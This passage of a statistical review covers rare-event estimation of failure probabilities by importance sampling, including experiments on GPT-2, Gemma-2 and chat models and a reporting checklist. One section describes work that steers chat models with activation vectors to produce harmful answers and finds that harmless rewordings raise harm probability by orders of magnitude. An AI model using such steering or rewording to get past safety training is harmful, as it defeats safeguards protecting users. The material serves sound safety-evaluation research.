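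The largest permitted bet is 1/(1−m/W). With this bet, N terms of zero multiply the stake by (1−m/W)^(−N), which reaches 20 when m is about 3.0·W/N. This equals the smallest valid bound derived above, so no method can do better after a run without failures. However, a single failure with weight W would reduce the stake to zero. Putting half of the initial stake on a more cautious strategy prevents this and raises the bound for W = 2 only from 6.0/N to 7.4/N. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas develop strategies that adjust the bet to the samples seen so far. In their simulations, the intervals are shorter than those from Hoeffding's inequality and empirical Bernstein inequalities.

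Hoeffding's inequality, which uses the range W but not the variance, would require 6×10¹² samples with W = 2 for a bound of 10⁻⁶. According to *On the near-optimality of betting confidence sets for bounded means* (2023), the Hoeffding and Bernstein intervals are special cases of betting.

The table shows roughly how many samples a typical run needs for a 95% upper bound of 10⁻⁶. The two weighted methods use an equal mixture of p and an ideal g.

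| True μ | Plain simulation | Empirical Bernstein | Largest bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Far below 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 17 million | 6 million |
| 5×10⁻⁷ | 12 million | 34 million | 12 million |
| 9×10⁻⁷ | 280 million | 170 million | 60 million |

If the system is much safer than required, plain simulation needs the fewest samples, even compared with importance sampling using a perfect g. Importance sampling saves samples only when μ is close to the limit, because the user then needs a precise estimate as well as protection against unseen failures.

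### Clipped weights

If the weights have no useful upper limit, the user can discard the large ones and bound what is lost. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* does this with data from the Bing search engine. Choose a cutoff R and set every weight above it to zero. The remaining terms are at most R, so an empirical Bernstein bound applies to their average. The discarded part of μ cannot be larger than the probability, under p, of all x with weights above R. One minus the average clipped weight estimates this probability. (For a quantity other than a failure, one multiplies it by the largest possible outcome M.)

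Part of the final interval's width comes from the limited sample size, and more data will reduce it. The rest comes from the discarded weights, and it shrinks only if the user changes the proposal or the cutoff. The researchers randomised a setting that determines how prominently ads appear, collected 22 million result pages over five weeks, and estimated the effects of settings they had not used. The estimates agreed closely with a separate live test in which the setting was about 18% lower. The part due to discarded weights grew sharply for settings further from the range they had explored.

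They set R to the fifth-largest weight in the data, although they acknowledge that the theory requires choosing R before seeing the data. In the shifted-exponential example with λ = 4 and N = 1000, discarding every weight above √N times the mean term lowers the expected estimate by 20%. Ionides's truncation, which caps the weights at that level, lowers it by 15%. Both estimates need an added allowance for this loss before they can serve as upper bounds.

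For rare failures, this allowance is usually far too large. A proposal that concentrates on failures gives its highest weights to ordinary inputs, which make up most of p. In the exponential example, q never samples a non-failure, so the average weight is about μ and the allowance is almost 1. Clipping suits the search-engine problem because there p and q overlap well.

*Anytime-valid off-policy inference for contextual bandits* (2022) also works without a uniform limit on the weights. This is consistent with the impossibility result because the weights of non-failures contain information that the terms z leave out. If q covers p, these weights contribute exactly 1−μ to the average. They are non-negative, so a lower bound on their contribution needs no limit on the tail, and subtracting that bound from 1 gives a valid upper bound on μ. This approach again needs many samples. In an equal mixture,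 about half of the samples are non-failures with weights close to 2, so the variance is about 1 and a bound of 10⁻⁶ would take nearly 3×10¹² samples.

Another approach assumes a limit on the overall mismatch between p and q instead of on individual weights. *Partition Function Estimation under Bounded f-Divergence* (2026) proves finite-sample bounds this way, including some that hold when the chi-square divergence is infinite. The user must know a limit on some divergence in advance. The paper also quotes an earlier result that the self-normalized estimate requires 4χ²/(βε²) samples for an absolute error of ε. With ε = 10⁻⁶ and β = 0.05, that is 8×10¹³ × χ² samples.

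### Median-of-means intervals

The median-of-means method divides the samples into blocks, averages each block and takes the median of the averages. One extreme value can spoil only one block. If the variance σ² is finite and the number of blocks is proportional to ln(1/β), the error is at most a constant times

σ·√(ln(1/β)/N)

with probability at least 1−β. This is as good, up to the constant, as the plain average achieves for normally distributed data. But the formula contains the true σ, so it describes the accuracy of the estimate without giving the user an interval.

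*Sub-Gaussian Confidence Intervals for Heavy-Tailed Data* (Hammouda, Minsker and Ndaoud, 2026) determines what else the user needs to know. It defines a number a between 0 and 1 that measures how much of the variance comes from observations of moderate size. The paper divides the squared deviations from the mean by σ², so that they average 1, and sets those above N·a/ln(1/β) to zero. It defines a as the largest value for which the resulting average is at least a. When rare, extreme observations produce most of the variance, a is close to zero.

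If the user knows a lower limit on a, there is a valid interval with a length proportional to

σ·√(ln(1/β)/(N·a)).

It estimates σ from the data, as the median of the block variances. The product N·a acts as an effective sample size and must be at least a constant times ln(1/β). Hammouda and colleagues also prove that no method can learn a from the data. An interval that is valid for small a must be almost as wide when the true a is large, because a run can miss the rare component that distinguishes the two cases.

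For log-normal weights with σ = 3 on the log scale and N = 1000, a is about 0.0005 at 95% confidence. The effective sample size is therefore about half a sample, too small for a useful interval. Unlike the usual ESS, this one depends on the true distribution, so a lucky run cannot inflate it.

In their simulations, Hammouda and colleagues compared their interval with Student's t and an earlier median-of-means interval on mixtures with a equal to 1, 0.25 and 0.1. Both older intervals undercovered as a fell, while the new one kept its stated coverage. Their method used a lower limit of 0.25 on a throughout, which was false for the last mixture, so the theorem does not explain the good coverage there.

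A defensive mixture bounds the variance without guesswork. Since no term exceeds W, z² is at most W·z, and the variance is at most W·μ. Substituting this for σ² gives a computable bound, but after a run without failures it is again a constant times W·ln(1/β)/N, so even with the median, the bound must still allow for unseen failures.

### A failure set that is too large on purpose

All the bounds so far allow for failures anywhere in the input space. Knowledge about the shape of the failure region can remove most of that allowance. In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation*, Arief, Huang and colleagues (2020) use such knowledge to construct a set that is certain to contain every failure, then estimate the probability of this larger set. They call the method Deep-PrAE.

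The certainty comes from an assumption called orthogonal monotonicity, which means that all inputs are non-negative and that if x fails, every x′ at least as large as x in each coordinate also fails. So if x is safe, every input that is no larger than x in any coordinate is also safe.

1. Draw inputs with any rare-event search, run the simulator on them and label each one safe or failing.
2. For each safe input, mark the box between it and the origin as safe. Everything outside these boxes is a set that contains all failures.
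3. Train a neural network to separate the two labels, and adjust its threshold until the region it classifies as safe lies entirely within the boxes. Its predicted failure set then still contains all failures, but has a smoother boundary.
4. Find the dominating points of this set, which are the most probable points of its separate parts, and sample from a mixture of normal distributions centred on them.
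5. Estimate the probability of the predicted failure set by importance sampling. The network decides whether a sample belongs to the set, so this step needs no further simulator runs.

The smoothing in step 3 matters because the boxes have many corners, and each corner can produce an unnecessary dominating point. In a two-dimensional example, the boxes alone gave 64 dominating points, while the network gave the correct number, two.

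The last step is easy because p is normal and the set is known. Suppose the set lies beyond a plane at distance d from the centre of p, in standard deviations, and the proposal moves the centre to the nearest point on the plane. Then no weight in the set exceeds e^(−d²/2). For a set with probability μ = 10⁻⁶, d is 4.75 and the largest weight is about 12μ, compared with two million times μ under an equal defensive mixture. With 10,000 samples, the empirical Bernstein bound is typically 7% above the probability of the set. If J dominating points each account for part of the set, the limit on the weights rises by at most a factor of J.

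In the two-dimensional example, Arief and colleagues used 10,000 samples to learn the set and 20,000 to estimate its probability. Some of the true probabilities were 10⁻²⁴ or less. A standard cross-entropy search with a single normal proposal found only one of the two ways to fail and underestimated μ by about half, but its reported relative error was below 5% in most settings. Deep-PrAE learned its set from the same search's samples, and its upper bound was above the true value in every setting. The boxes alone also gave valid bounds, but these were up to 100 times higher.

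In their second example, a car spends 60 seconds following a human-driven car that makes 15 random accelerations. At one setting, the boxes produced 5,644 dominating points and the network produced 42. Arief and colleagues calculate that checking whether the crash probability is below 10⁻⁸ would take 1000 simulator runs and about 400 seconds, compared with 3.7 months for plain simulation. Plain simulation found no crashes, so there is no independent value to compare with the bounds.

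They also describe this driving problem as only close to orthogonally monotone, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to it. If monotonicity fails, the box of a safe input may contain real failures. The method then excludes those failures from the set, and the importance-sampling step does not reveal the omission. The labelled inputs provide a partial check, since a failing input inside the box of a safe one disproves the assumption, but the assumption can still be false when no such pair is found. For language models the assumption has no obvious meaning, because tokens have no natural order from less to more extreme.

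The other assumptions mainly affect efficiency. The longer version of the work, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (Arief, Bai and colleagues, 2021), extends the theory of dominating points to most light-tailed distributions, but the user must still know p. A poorly trained network raises the bound but doesn't invalidate it. The increase is hard to limit in advance, because one term in the theoretical guarantee shrinks only like n^(−1/d) for n labelled inputs in d dimensions. In the 15-dimensional driving example, halving that term takes about 33,000 times as many simulator runs.

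## Experiments on driving policies, neural networks and language models

Guaranteed bounds require a limit on the weights or knowledge of the failure region's shape, and users of a learned system often have neither. They can still test an estimator on events whose probability they already know, but such events are hard to find, because plain simulation can confirm a probability only if failures are frequent enough to occur in the runs.

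### Events with known probabilities down to 10⁻⁹

Yang and colleagues avoided this problem by choosing events simple enough that they could calculate the probabilities another way. In most of their 319 test events, failure means that a particular token appears in the first 10, 30 or 50 tokens that a model generates after a fixed prompt, such as "Once upon a time". They used GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and the newer Gemma-2, which has about 2.6 billion. For each event, they trained a copy of the model to produce the token more often and used this copy as the proposal q.

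The reference values come from ordinary samples of the original model. A token v can appear for the first time at only one position, so μ is the sum, over positions, of the probability that v first appears there. Given the text so far, the model reports the exact probability that v comes next. Each sampled text therefore contributes

the sum of p(v | text so far) over all positions before v has appeared,

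and the average contribution is an unbiased estimate of μ. A text adds a small positive amount even if it never contains v, whereas in plain simulation it would add zero. The same texts also give references for every other token in the vocabulary.

With 1,024,000 texts per model and length, the relative standard error was 0.74% for the rarest 50-token event on GPT-2 (μ = 4.0×10⁻⁹) and 1.3% for the rarest event on Gemma-2 (μ = 1.1×10⁻⁹).

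Two smaller groups of events have less precise reference values. Ten events require three tokens, in a given order or in any order. A text contributes to the reference estimate only after two of the three have appeared, and the relative standard error rises to between 7% and 9% for the rarest events, which have probabilities of a few in a million. In another 63 events, a text fails if a simple classifier scores it above a profanity threshold. Their reference values come from direct counts, and the rarest event, with a probability of 6×10⁻⁵, occurred in 32 of 512,000 texts. The checks at 10⁻⁹ therefore apply only to single tokens.

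Even those reference values could be too low. A set of opening phrases with a total probability of 2.9×10⁻⁶ has about a 5% chance of being absent from all 1,024,000 texts. If the target token followed these phrases one time in a thousand, they would contribute 2.9×10⁻⁹ to μ, almost three times the reference value of the rarest Gemma-2 event, and the reported standard error would not reflect the omission. The importance-sampling estimates provide a partial check because they use samples from a different distribution. For five tokens with probabilities from 6×10⁻⁴ to 1.4×10⁻⁸, these estimates were between 0.65 and 1.36 times the reference values.

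### Why mean squared error misleads

Yang and colleagues trained a copy, froze it, and drew 500 batches of 128 texts, which gave 500 estimates of the same μ. They did not repeat the training, so the results leave out variation between trained copies.

The usual summary of such repetitions is the relative mean squared error, the average of (μ̂/μ − 1)² over the runs. An underestimate adds at most 1 to the sum being averaged, while an estimate of 10μ adds 81 and one of 100μ adds 9,801. The true relative mean squared error can therefore depend mostly on overestimates too rare to appear in a few hundred runs.

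In the unseen-region example, 1% of runs reach the region that holds most of μ, and the true relative mean squared error is 81. But 37% of experiments with 100 runs never reach that region, and those experiments give a value of 0.81. An experimenter who used such values to compare two proposals could easily prefer the worse one.

Comparing relative mean squared error with that of plain simulation can make a poor estimator look good. For an event with probability μ near 10⁻¹⁰, Yang and colleagues' importance-sampling estimates were widely scattered and mostly too low, yet this event had the largest improvement over plain simulation of any they plotted. With 128 samples, plain simulation of this event has a relative mean squared error of 1/(128μ), or about 8×10⁷. An estimator that always returns zero has a relative mean squared error of exactly 1, so by this measure it would improve on plain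 simulation by a factor of about 80 million.

They use the quantile log error instead:

E₀.₉₅ = the 95th percentile, over repeated runs, of |log₁₀(μ̂/μ)|.

A quantile log error of 1 means that 95% of the estimates are within a factor of ten of μ. An estimate of zero counts as an infinite error, so an estimator that misses every failure in more than 5% of runs gets the worst possible score. In the unseen-region example, 99% of runs return a tenth of μ, so the quantile log error is 1, and 100 runs are enough to see this.

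Under this measure, estimates that are always too low by some factor, such as ten, get the same score as estimates that are always too high by that factor, although only the low estimates would lead someone to approve an unsafe system. Yang and colleagues therefore also plot the 2.5% and 97.5% quantiles of the estimates. The measure also leaves out the worst 5% of runs. It requires a known μ, so a user cannot compute it for a new failure.

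### Accuracy with 128 samples

For the 60 GPT-2 token events with probabilities between 10⁻⁹ and 10⁻⁷, the average quantile log error was 1.17 with 128 samples per estimate. For a typical event in this range, 95% of the estimates were therefore within a factor of about 15 of the true value. Plain simulation with the same number of samples would almost always return zero. The error stayed about the same as the events became rarer. It was generally larger on Gemma-2, and Yang and colleagues think this may be because Gemma-2's vocabulary of 256,000 tokens is about five times the size of GPT-2's.

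They also measured how many samples each method needs to get 95% of its estimates within a factor of ten. Plain simulation needs about 3/μ samples, the point at which the chance of seeing no failure falls to 5%. Each row of the table gives averages over ten events with probabilities between 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷.

| Model | Tokens generated | Importance sampling | Plain simulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small | 10 | 349 | 87 million |
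| GPT-2 Small | 30 | 255 | 77 million |
| GPT-2 Small | 50 | 1,103 | 92 million |
| Gemma-2 | 10 | 1,445 | 135 million |

These figures leave out the computing time needed to train the copy. Including it reduces the advantage on GPT-2 to between about 950 and 1,750 times less computing time. For common events, training takes more computing than it saves. With training included, estimating the probability of one three-token event, which was 0.3%, took about 60 times as much computing as plain simulation.

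A factor of ten is a loose target. Plain simulation meets it with about three expected failures, even though its relative standard error is then still 58%. The advantage of importance sampling shrank as Yang and colleagues tightened the target, and the strictest target in their averaged plots is a factor of about three. When an estimator did not meet the target within 64,000 samples, they extended the data by bootstrapping and then, if necessary, by adding simulated results from plain simulation. They warn that the resulting sample budgets are not statistical lower bounds.

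There is also little reason to stop at 128 samples. Training a copy for 50-token texts took 1,067 seconds, and drawing 128 samples from it takes about three seconds. Drawing 10,000 samples would take only about a quarter as long as the training and would give a much better view of the largest weights.

Events that can happen in several ways were harder. For the rarest event that required three tokens in a fixed order, the method needed about 2,100 times fewer samples than plain simulation. For the same three tokens in any order, it needed 196 times fewer. The copy has to produce all six possible orders in roughly the right proportions.

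### Effective sample size as training feedback

A copy that produces the target token more often may do so in only a few kinds of text, which would make it a poor proposal. Yang and colleagues therefore penalise the copy for departing from the original model. They adjust the penalty during training, increasing it when the ratio of the effective sample size to the number of samples falls below a target. They compute this ratio from all the weights until 10% of a batch fails, and from the weights of the failures alone after that.

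With their published settings, the first of these two stages can only weaken the penalty. Its target is 0.005, but the computed ESS is always at least 1, so with batches of 128 the ratio is at least 1/128, or 0.0078. The second stage has a target of 0.1 and can either weaken or strengthen the penalty. Just after the switch, however, a batch has about 13 failures, so the ratio is at least 1/13, or 0.077, even if one weight makes up the whole estimate.

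A ratio of 0.1 is also a low target. If 30% of 128 samples fail, that ratio gives an in-event ESS of about 4 and a relative standard error of about 50%, even if the observed weights are representative. This is consistent with the size of the errors that Yang and colleagues measured.

They caution that the observed weights "cannot certify coverage of unobserved event paths". In their small discrete example, the proposal concentrated on one side of the failure region. Most batches contained no sample from the other side, so most estimates of χ², the mismatch within the failure region, were far below the true value.

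In the same example, estimates of a different measure were accurate. This was the Kullback–Leibler divergence with the two distributions exchanged,

the average of ln(μ/(r·w)) over failures drawn from q,

where r is the fraction of samples from q that fail. Rare regions hardly affect this average because q seldom visits them, so a typical batch gives nearly the right value. That makes the divergence a stable training penalty, and the penalty Yang and colleagues use is a version that compares the two models over all texts. It does not provide a test for missing failures, however, because the formula contains μ. In the unseen-region example every weight in a typical run is 0.1μ, and the divergence is ln 10, or 2.3, which would be a clear warning. A user who has only the estimate would put 0.1μ in place of μ and get zero.

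This problem arose in their other experiments when the penalty was too weak. The copy collapsed onto a small set of texts, and the estimate of μ was far too low. The same thing happened with a version of the cross-entropy method that trained the copy to imitate its own highest-scoring texts. Another version hardly made the failures more frequent.

Yang and colleagues also created a mismatch on purpose. They trained a copy of GPT-2 to produce the word "connect" and used it to estimate the probability of events that could also occur through other words. The error grew as they added more of these words. A similar problem arises whenever the training signal covers only some of the ways a system can fail, which is probably usual for harmful behaviour.

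### Other estimators for language models

In the first of these methods, from Wu and Hilton's *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (2024), the randomness came from the input instead. Wu and Hilton always took the model's most probable next token and estimated how often it would be a particular target token when the input was drawn at random. Their proposals were input distributions that a search had moved towards the target. According to Yang and colleagues, Wu and Hilton's comparison values came from plain samples with few hits and had a high variance.

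Angell and colleagues estimate how often a model gives a harmful answer to a fixed request, which is closer to what a developer wants to know. They make the model less safe by adding a vector to its internal activations, and use 10% of the requests to choose one such setting for each model. With 1,000 samples per request, most of their estimates agreed with reference estimates from 10,000 plain samples. They conclude that the method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain simulation and can estimate probabilities of about 10⁻⁴ from 500 samples.

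The references limit what this agreement can prove. The smallest possible nonzero value is 10⁻⁴, from a single harmful answer, and its exact 95% interval runs from 2.5×10⁻⁶ to 5.6×10⁻⁴. Even ten harmful answers, a reference of 10⁻³, leave an interval from 4.8×10⁻⁴ to 1.8×10⁻³. (Angell and colleagues misprint the upper limit as 1.8×10⁻⁴.)

The comparison also leaves out requests whose reference was zero, which distorts the results for rare failures. Suppose many requests have a true probability of 10⁻⁵. About one in ten of them produces a harmful answer within 10,000 samples, and its reference is then at least ten times too high. Because the comparison includes only these requests, an accurate importance-sampling estimate looks at least ten times too low. The plot cannot show how much of the gap comes from the reference and how much from real error in the estimate.

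They measure error as the average log ratio between an estimate and its reference, and replace any estimate below 10⁻⁶ with 10⁻⁶. This floor prevents infinite errors when an estimate is zero, but its value affects the result. At a failure probability of 10⁻⁴, 95% of plain runs with 500 samples contain no failure, and each of these counts as an error of two orders of magnitude. With a floor of 10⁻⁸, each would count as four orders, and importance sampling's advantage would appear larger.

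Some of the printed estimates are far smaller than any of the references. For one request, the estimated probability of a harmful answer from Phi-4, one of the models tested, is 5.0×10⁻¹². The true probability may be that small, or the estimate may be too low because the altered model produced harmful answers that the original almost never gives and missed the ones it does give. Ten thousand plain samples without a harmful answer would show only that the probability is below about 3×10⁻⁴. In the main text, Angell and colleagues report no interval or tail diagnostic for individual estimates that could help distinguish between these explanations.

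This matters for their finding that harmless-looking rewording can change the probability of harm by several orders of magnitude. For the request just mentioned, the most harmful of 25 rewordings had an estimated probability of 1.5×10⁻³. They confirmed by plain sampling that the rewordings with the highest estimates produce harmful answers more quickly, so the high end of the range is sound. But the size of the change also depends on the lowest estimates, which they could not check.

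They then used 30% of 7,725 reworded requests to predict the worst request among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but the estimates for both groups came from the same method. If the method missed the same kinds of harmful answer in both groups, the predictions would still agree with the estimates.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, attach intervals to their estimates. Their model has 8 million parameters and writes children's stories, and the rare event is a story that is very hard to read by a standard formula. Starting from one story, they repeatedly cut it at a random point, let the model write a new ending, and accept or reject the result by a rule that favours high scores. This produces a chain of dependent samples without training a proposal. They ran chains with ten strengths of preference in each direction and combined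 them by reweighting, with the unknown normalising constants estimated from the same data.

The comparison sample was about 4.2 million stories drawn directly. An event with probability 10⁻⁶ would occur about four times in that sample, so direct sampling cannot confirm the chains' estimates below that probability. Those estimates extend several orders of magnitude lower.

The 96% intervals come from a percentile bootstrap that resamples whole chains, which is the right unit because samples within a chain depend on each other. The stated numbers of steps imply only ten chains for each tail. If the results of ten chains were normally distributed, such an interval would cover the truth about 92% of the time instead of 96%. The intervals also don't account for bias from chains that are too short. When Dorman and colleagues doubled the length of the chains, some tail estimates changed by about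 as much as the half-width of the interval. They conclude that the tail estimates are probably of the right order of magnitude, and caution against taking the intervals' stated coverage literally.

Yang and colleagues tested this method on five of their own events, giving it 38% more computing time than their own method used for one estimate. The estimates for the two most probable events were good, at 6.0×10⁻⁴ for a true value of 6.2×10⁻⁴ and 7.4×10⁻⁶ for a true value of 1.1×10⁻⁵. For the other three, with probabilities from 1.8×10⁻⁶ to 1.4×10⁻⁸, no chain produced the token, so the estimate was zero. Yang and colleagues used the same settings for every event, and Dorman and colleagues might have tuned them better.

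Chains can miss the event in this way and still pass the Gelman–Rubin test, which Dorman and colleagues use to remove chains that have not converged. The test compares chains with each other, so chains that all miss the same event can agree perfectly. Resampling such chains would give a confidence interval from zero to zero.

### Driving, image classifiers and engineering systems

Plain simulation can check rare failures of a driving policy or an image classifier only down to a similar level. Bai and colleagues could use it to confirm their digit-recognition estimates only at the higher noise levels, and Arief and colleagues observed no crashes with it to compare with their bound.

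Webb and colleagues use splitting, which doesn't need a trained proposal. According to Yang and colleagues, the method sets a series of score thresholds that lead towards a violation and estimates the probability of passing each one given that the previous one was passed. Six steps with a probability of one tenth each give 10⁻⁶. Splitting has no heavy-tailed weights, but it can still miss part of the failure region. If no sample near one way of failing survives an early step, the later steps start with no samples there.

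Structural and mechanical engineers use the same idea under the name subset simulation. Helal and Elvira (2025), in *Efficient rare event estimation for multimodal and high-dimensional system reliability*, combine it with importance sampling. They point out that an earlier combination updates a single proposal from the best sample found so far, which can pull the proposal toward one failure mode and undersample the others. Their method moves several proposals at once and divides p by the density of the whole mixture.

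An example they use to explain subset simulation shows how much a single proposal could miss. It has two standard normal inputs and fails when

x₂ + 0.7·(x₁ − 0.1)² is at least 5.

The two most likely ways to fail lie on opposite sides of the centre, at distances of about 2.5 and 2.7. By direct calculation, the less likely side contributes more than a third of μ. Samples from a normal proposal of unit spread centred on the nearer point would almost never reach that side, so the estimate would be about 60% of the true value, with a small standard error.

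Gao and Karniadakis (2025), in *Safe Cross-Entropy-Based Importance Sampling for Rare Event Simulations*, deal more directly with heavy-tailed weights. They observe that cross-entropy searches with light-tailed proposals become slow and unstable when μ is very small. They add a heavy-tailed component to the mixture and reduce its share as the search goes on. Any upper bound this component puts on the weights is inversely proportional to its share, so the bound is loosest in the last round, which supplies the final estimate.

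The search they build on stops when the coefficient of variation of certain weights falls below a tolerance. These weights, which are different from p/q, compare the failure event with a smoothed version of it. Apart from a constant factor, they are zero for a safe sample and between 1 and 2 for a failure. The coefficient therefore depends almost entirely on what fraction of samples fail, and it falls below 1 once slightly more than half of them do. A proposal that covers only one of several ways to fail can meet the tolerance as easily as one that covers them all.

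The table lists the studies with learned or simulated control systems whose checks and uncertainty measures can be compared.

| Study | System | Reference | Rarest probability checked | Uncertainty reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | GPT-2 Small and Gemma-2 | Exact next-token probabilities, averaged over a million texts | 10⁻⁹ | Quantile log error over repeated estimates |
| Dorman and colleagues | Small story-writing model | 4.2 million plain samples | About 10⁻⁶ | 96% bootstrap interval over chains |
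| Angell and colleagues | Five chat models | 10,000 plain samples per request | 10⁻⁴ | Average log ratio to the reference |
| Dietrich and colleagues | Braking controller | Known failure probability | 8×10⁻³ | Guaranteed upper bound |
| Arief and colleagues | Car following a human driver | None | None | Upper bound that depends on the shape of the failure region |

None of these entries gives the measured coverage of a normal interval, but Yang and colleagues have almost everything needed to calculate it, including 500 batches with their weights and an accurate value of μ for each event. They could compute the normal interval for every batch without new samples, which would measure coverage to within about one percentage point if it were near 95%. Counting the intervals that lie entirely below μ would show how often a developer who relied on them would underestimate the risk.

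## What a report of a failure probability should state

Readers cannot easily compare the uncertainty measures in these studies, and few of them help to judge whether a run missed its largest weights. Authors can fix much of this by reporting about ten facts for each run, most of which take almost no computation.

### Guidance on error bars in AI evaluation

Most existing guidance concerns benchmark scores, where a model passes or fails each question. Normal intervals can undercover even there. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) simulated benchmarks of 3 to 100 questions, drawing the true accuracy uniformly between 0 and 1. With 100 questions, nominal 95% normal intervals contained the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time, and bootstrap intervals also undercovered. Both intervals have zero width if a model gets every question right or every question wrong. Bowyer and colleagues recommend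 Wilson intervals, a standard correction for proportions, or Bayesian intervals with a uniform prior.

Their Bayesian interval can miss the true probability when failures are rare, because it cuts off 2.5% of the posterior probability at each end. After 1000 samples without a failure, it runs from 2.5×10⁻⁵ to 3.7×10⁻³, so if the true probability is 10⁻⁶, it misses in 99.9% of runs. The simulations could not reveal this problem because they drew accuracies uniformly, and such draws almost never lie that close to 0 or 1. The Wilson interval for the same data runs from 0 to 3.8×10⁻³, and the exact one-sided bound is 3.0×10⁻³. None of these formulas applies to weighted terms, because they require each sample to count as 0 or 1.

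Questions about the same text are not independent, and Bowyer and colleagues found that confidence intervals that ignore this contain the true value less often than their stated level. The usual correction for such clusters also failed on small benchmarks. *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems* (2026) applies a similar idea to planning an evaluation's precision. Dependence also matters for importance sampling, because whatever a fitted proposal misses is missing from all of its samples.

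Under the author checklist attached to *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees* (2026), authors should explain which source of variation any error bars capture, how they calculated them and what they assumed. If they have not checked normality, they should preferably report two standard errors instead of claiming 96% confidence. This relabeling helps little with heavy-tailed weights, because the standard error itself is usually too small. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a set of reporting questions for AI evaluations, also covers sensitivity analyses and how conclusions relate to decision criteria that authors specified in advance.

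### The form, filled in for one run

The table shows a completed form for the shifted-exponential example with μ = 10⁻⁶, λ = 4 and N = 1000. The run is typical of those with no weight above 44μ. Suppose the fitted tail index equals the true value of 0.75.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Failure event and p | x exceeds 13.8, where x is exponential with rate 1 |
| Samples and failures | 1000 samples, 1000 failures |
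| Proposal | 13.8 plus an exponential variable with rate 4, fixed before sampling |
| Estimate | 8.2×10⁻⁷ (log₁₀ = −6.1) |
| Normal interval | 7.1×10⁻⁷ to 9.3×10⁻⁷, probably too low and too narrow |
| k-hat for the weighted failure terms | 0.75 ± 0.18, threshold 0.67, suggested minimum 10,000 failures |
| Largest term's share of the total | 3.7% |
| Repeats of the full procedure | None |
| Range from the fitted Pareto tail | 0.9×10⁻⁶ to 2.1×10⁻⁶ for k-hat ± one standard error, no upper limit at two |
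| Guaranteed lower bound, 95% | 7×10⁻⁷ |
| Guaranteed upper bound, 95% | None from this run, 3×10⁻³ from 1000 failure-free plain samples |

An honest author could summarise the run in one sentence:

> If the inputs follow the assumed exponential distribution, the failure probability is roughly 10⁻⁶ (estimate 8×10⁻⁷) and at least 7×10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence. This run cannot set an upper limit, and estimates from weights this uneven are too low about three times in four.

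A report that gives the normal interval should give the tail index beside it. A reader who saw only "7.1 to 9.3×10⁻⁷, 95% confidence" would conclude that the system meets a limit of 10⁻⁶ with some margin, when its failure probability is exactly 10⁻⁶.

### What each item contributes

The definition of the event has to include a unit of exposure. For a language model, μ could be the probability of failure per answer, per conversation or per task that takes an agent several hours, and these probabilities can differ by orders of magnitude. The report should also state where p came from and which program or person decided what counts as a failure.

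The number of failures limits the run's precision, since the in-event ESS cannot exceed it, and also determines the k-hat threshold. In the worked run all 1000 samples fail, so the threshold for 1000 failures applies.

Authors should fix the proposal q first, then draw new samples and publish the result whatever it is. Suppose a team instead runs the worked example ten times and publishes the run with the smallest standard error. That run is the one that came closest to missing the tail altogether. It will typically have an estimate of about 0.78μ and a standard error of about 0.04μ, so the estimate is more than five standard errors too low. Reusing the samples that shaped q has a similar effect, because the fitting procedure raises q at exactly those points, which lowers their weights.

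A logarithmic scale suits estimates that can be wrong by a factor of ten. It also avoids error bars that include negative probabilities. On a linear scale, the lower end of a 95% normal interval falls below zero once the relative standard error exceeds 51%. The author checklist warns about symmetric error bars like these.

The k-hat entry needs a standard error because a single value can easily fall on the wrong side of the threshold. The worked run is luckier than most in this respect. Runs with no weight above 44μ have an average fitted k of about 0.62, so most of them pass, but a standard error of 0.17 shows that the pass is not secure. If the author can derive k from the formulas for p and q, as in this example, the exact value is better. Vehtari and colleagues also give a rough effective sample size for a given tail index,

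N / 10^(k/(1−k)),

which they describe as optimistic. With k = 0.75 and N = 1000 it equals 1, although the ESS computed from the observed weights is 177.

A reader can estimate the share of μ that the run missed by dividing the largest term's share by 1 − k-hat. Here that gives 3.7% / (1 − k-hat) = 15%, close to the true figure of 18%. The range in the table also corrects for the missing share, by dividing the estimate by one minus that share, N^(−(1−k)), with k set one standard error below and above k-hat. At two standard errors above, k is greater than 1 and the fitted tail has no finite mean. The calculation is crude because it ignores errors in the fitted scale, but it shows how poorly the run constrains the upper end.

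Each repeat of the full procedure includes the search for q. A report should list the separate estimates and describe where the failures in each repeat lie, because searches that find different regions can give the same wrong estimate. The worked run had no search, and the formula for q guarantees that it covers every failure, so repeats would only add samples. For a trained proposal, "none" in this row would be a serious gap.

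The lower bound comes from the test that Zhu and Duchi proved valid. It happens to be almost the same as the lower end of the normal interval, but it holds for any tail index. An upper bound would have required a different proposal, since this one has unbounded weights. Even an equal defensive mixture could not guarantee a probability below 6×10⁻³ with 1000 samples. The estimate is near 10⁻⁶ and the guarantee is 3×10⁻³, so much of the safety claim depends on assumptions about the tail.

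### Choosing a standard of evidence

People who publish or use these estimates follow at least four standards, which lead to different conclusions about the worked run.

| Standard | Result for the worked run | Suitable decision |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse to report above the k-hat threshold | No estimate | Screening many estimates when a few can be recomputed |
| Publish a model-based interval | About 0.9 to 2.1×10⁻⁶, with an uncertain upper end | Weighing costs when errors in both directions matter |
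| Accept only guaranteed bounds | At least 7×10⁻⁷, at most 3×10⁻³ with the plain run | Approving a system whose failure would be catastrophic |
| Accept order-of-magnitude accuracy | About 10⁻⁶ | Ranking risks and deciding where to look next |

(Each guaranteed bound has 95% confidence on its own, so the two together have at least 90%.)

Refusing to report a result when the check fails works well if little is lost. In leave-one-out cross-validation, there is one estimate per data point, and a statistician can refit the model for the few points that fail. Vehtari and colleagues likewise recommend the usual standard error only below the threshold. For a single safety estimate, outright refusal discards the lower bound, which would be enough to reject the system if the limit were 10⁻⁷. It also tempts people to try again. About a third of such runs pass the check at N = 1000, so a team that makes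 three attempts has a 70% chance of at least one pass. By a rough calculation, two thirds of the passing runs have no weight above 44μ, so the published estimates would be even lower on average than the unfiltered ones.

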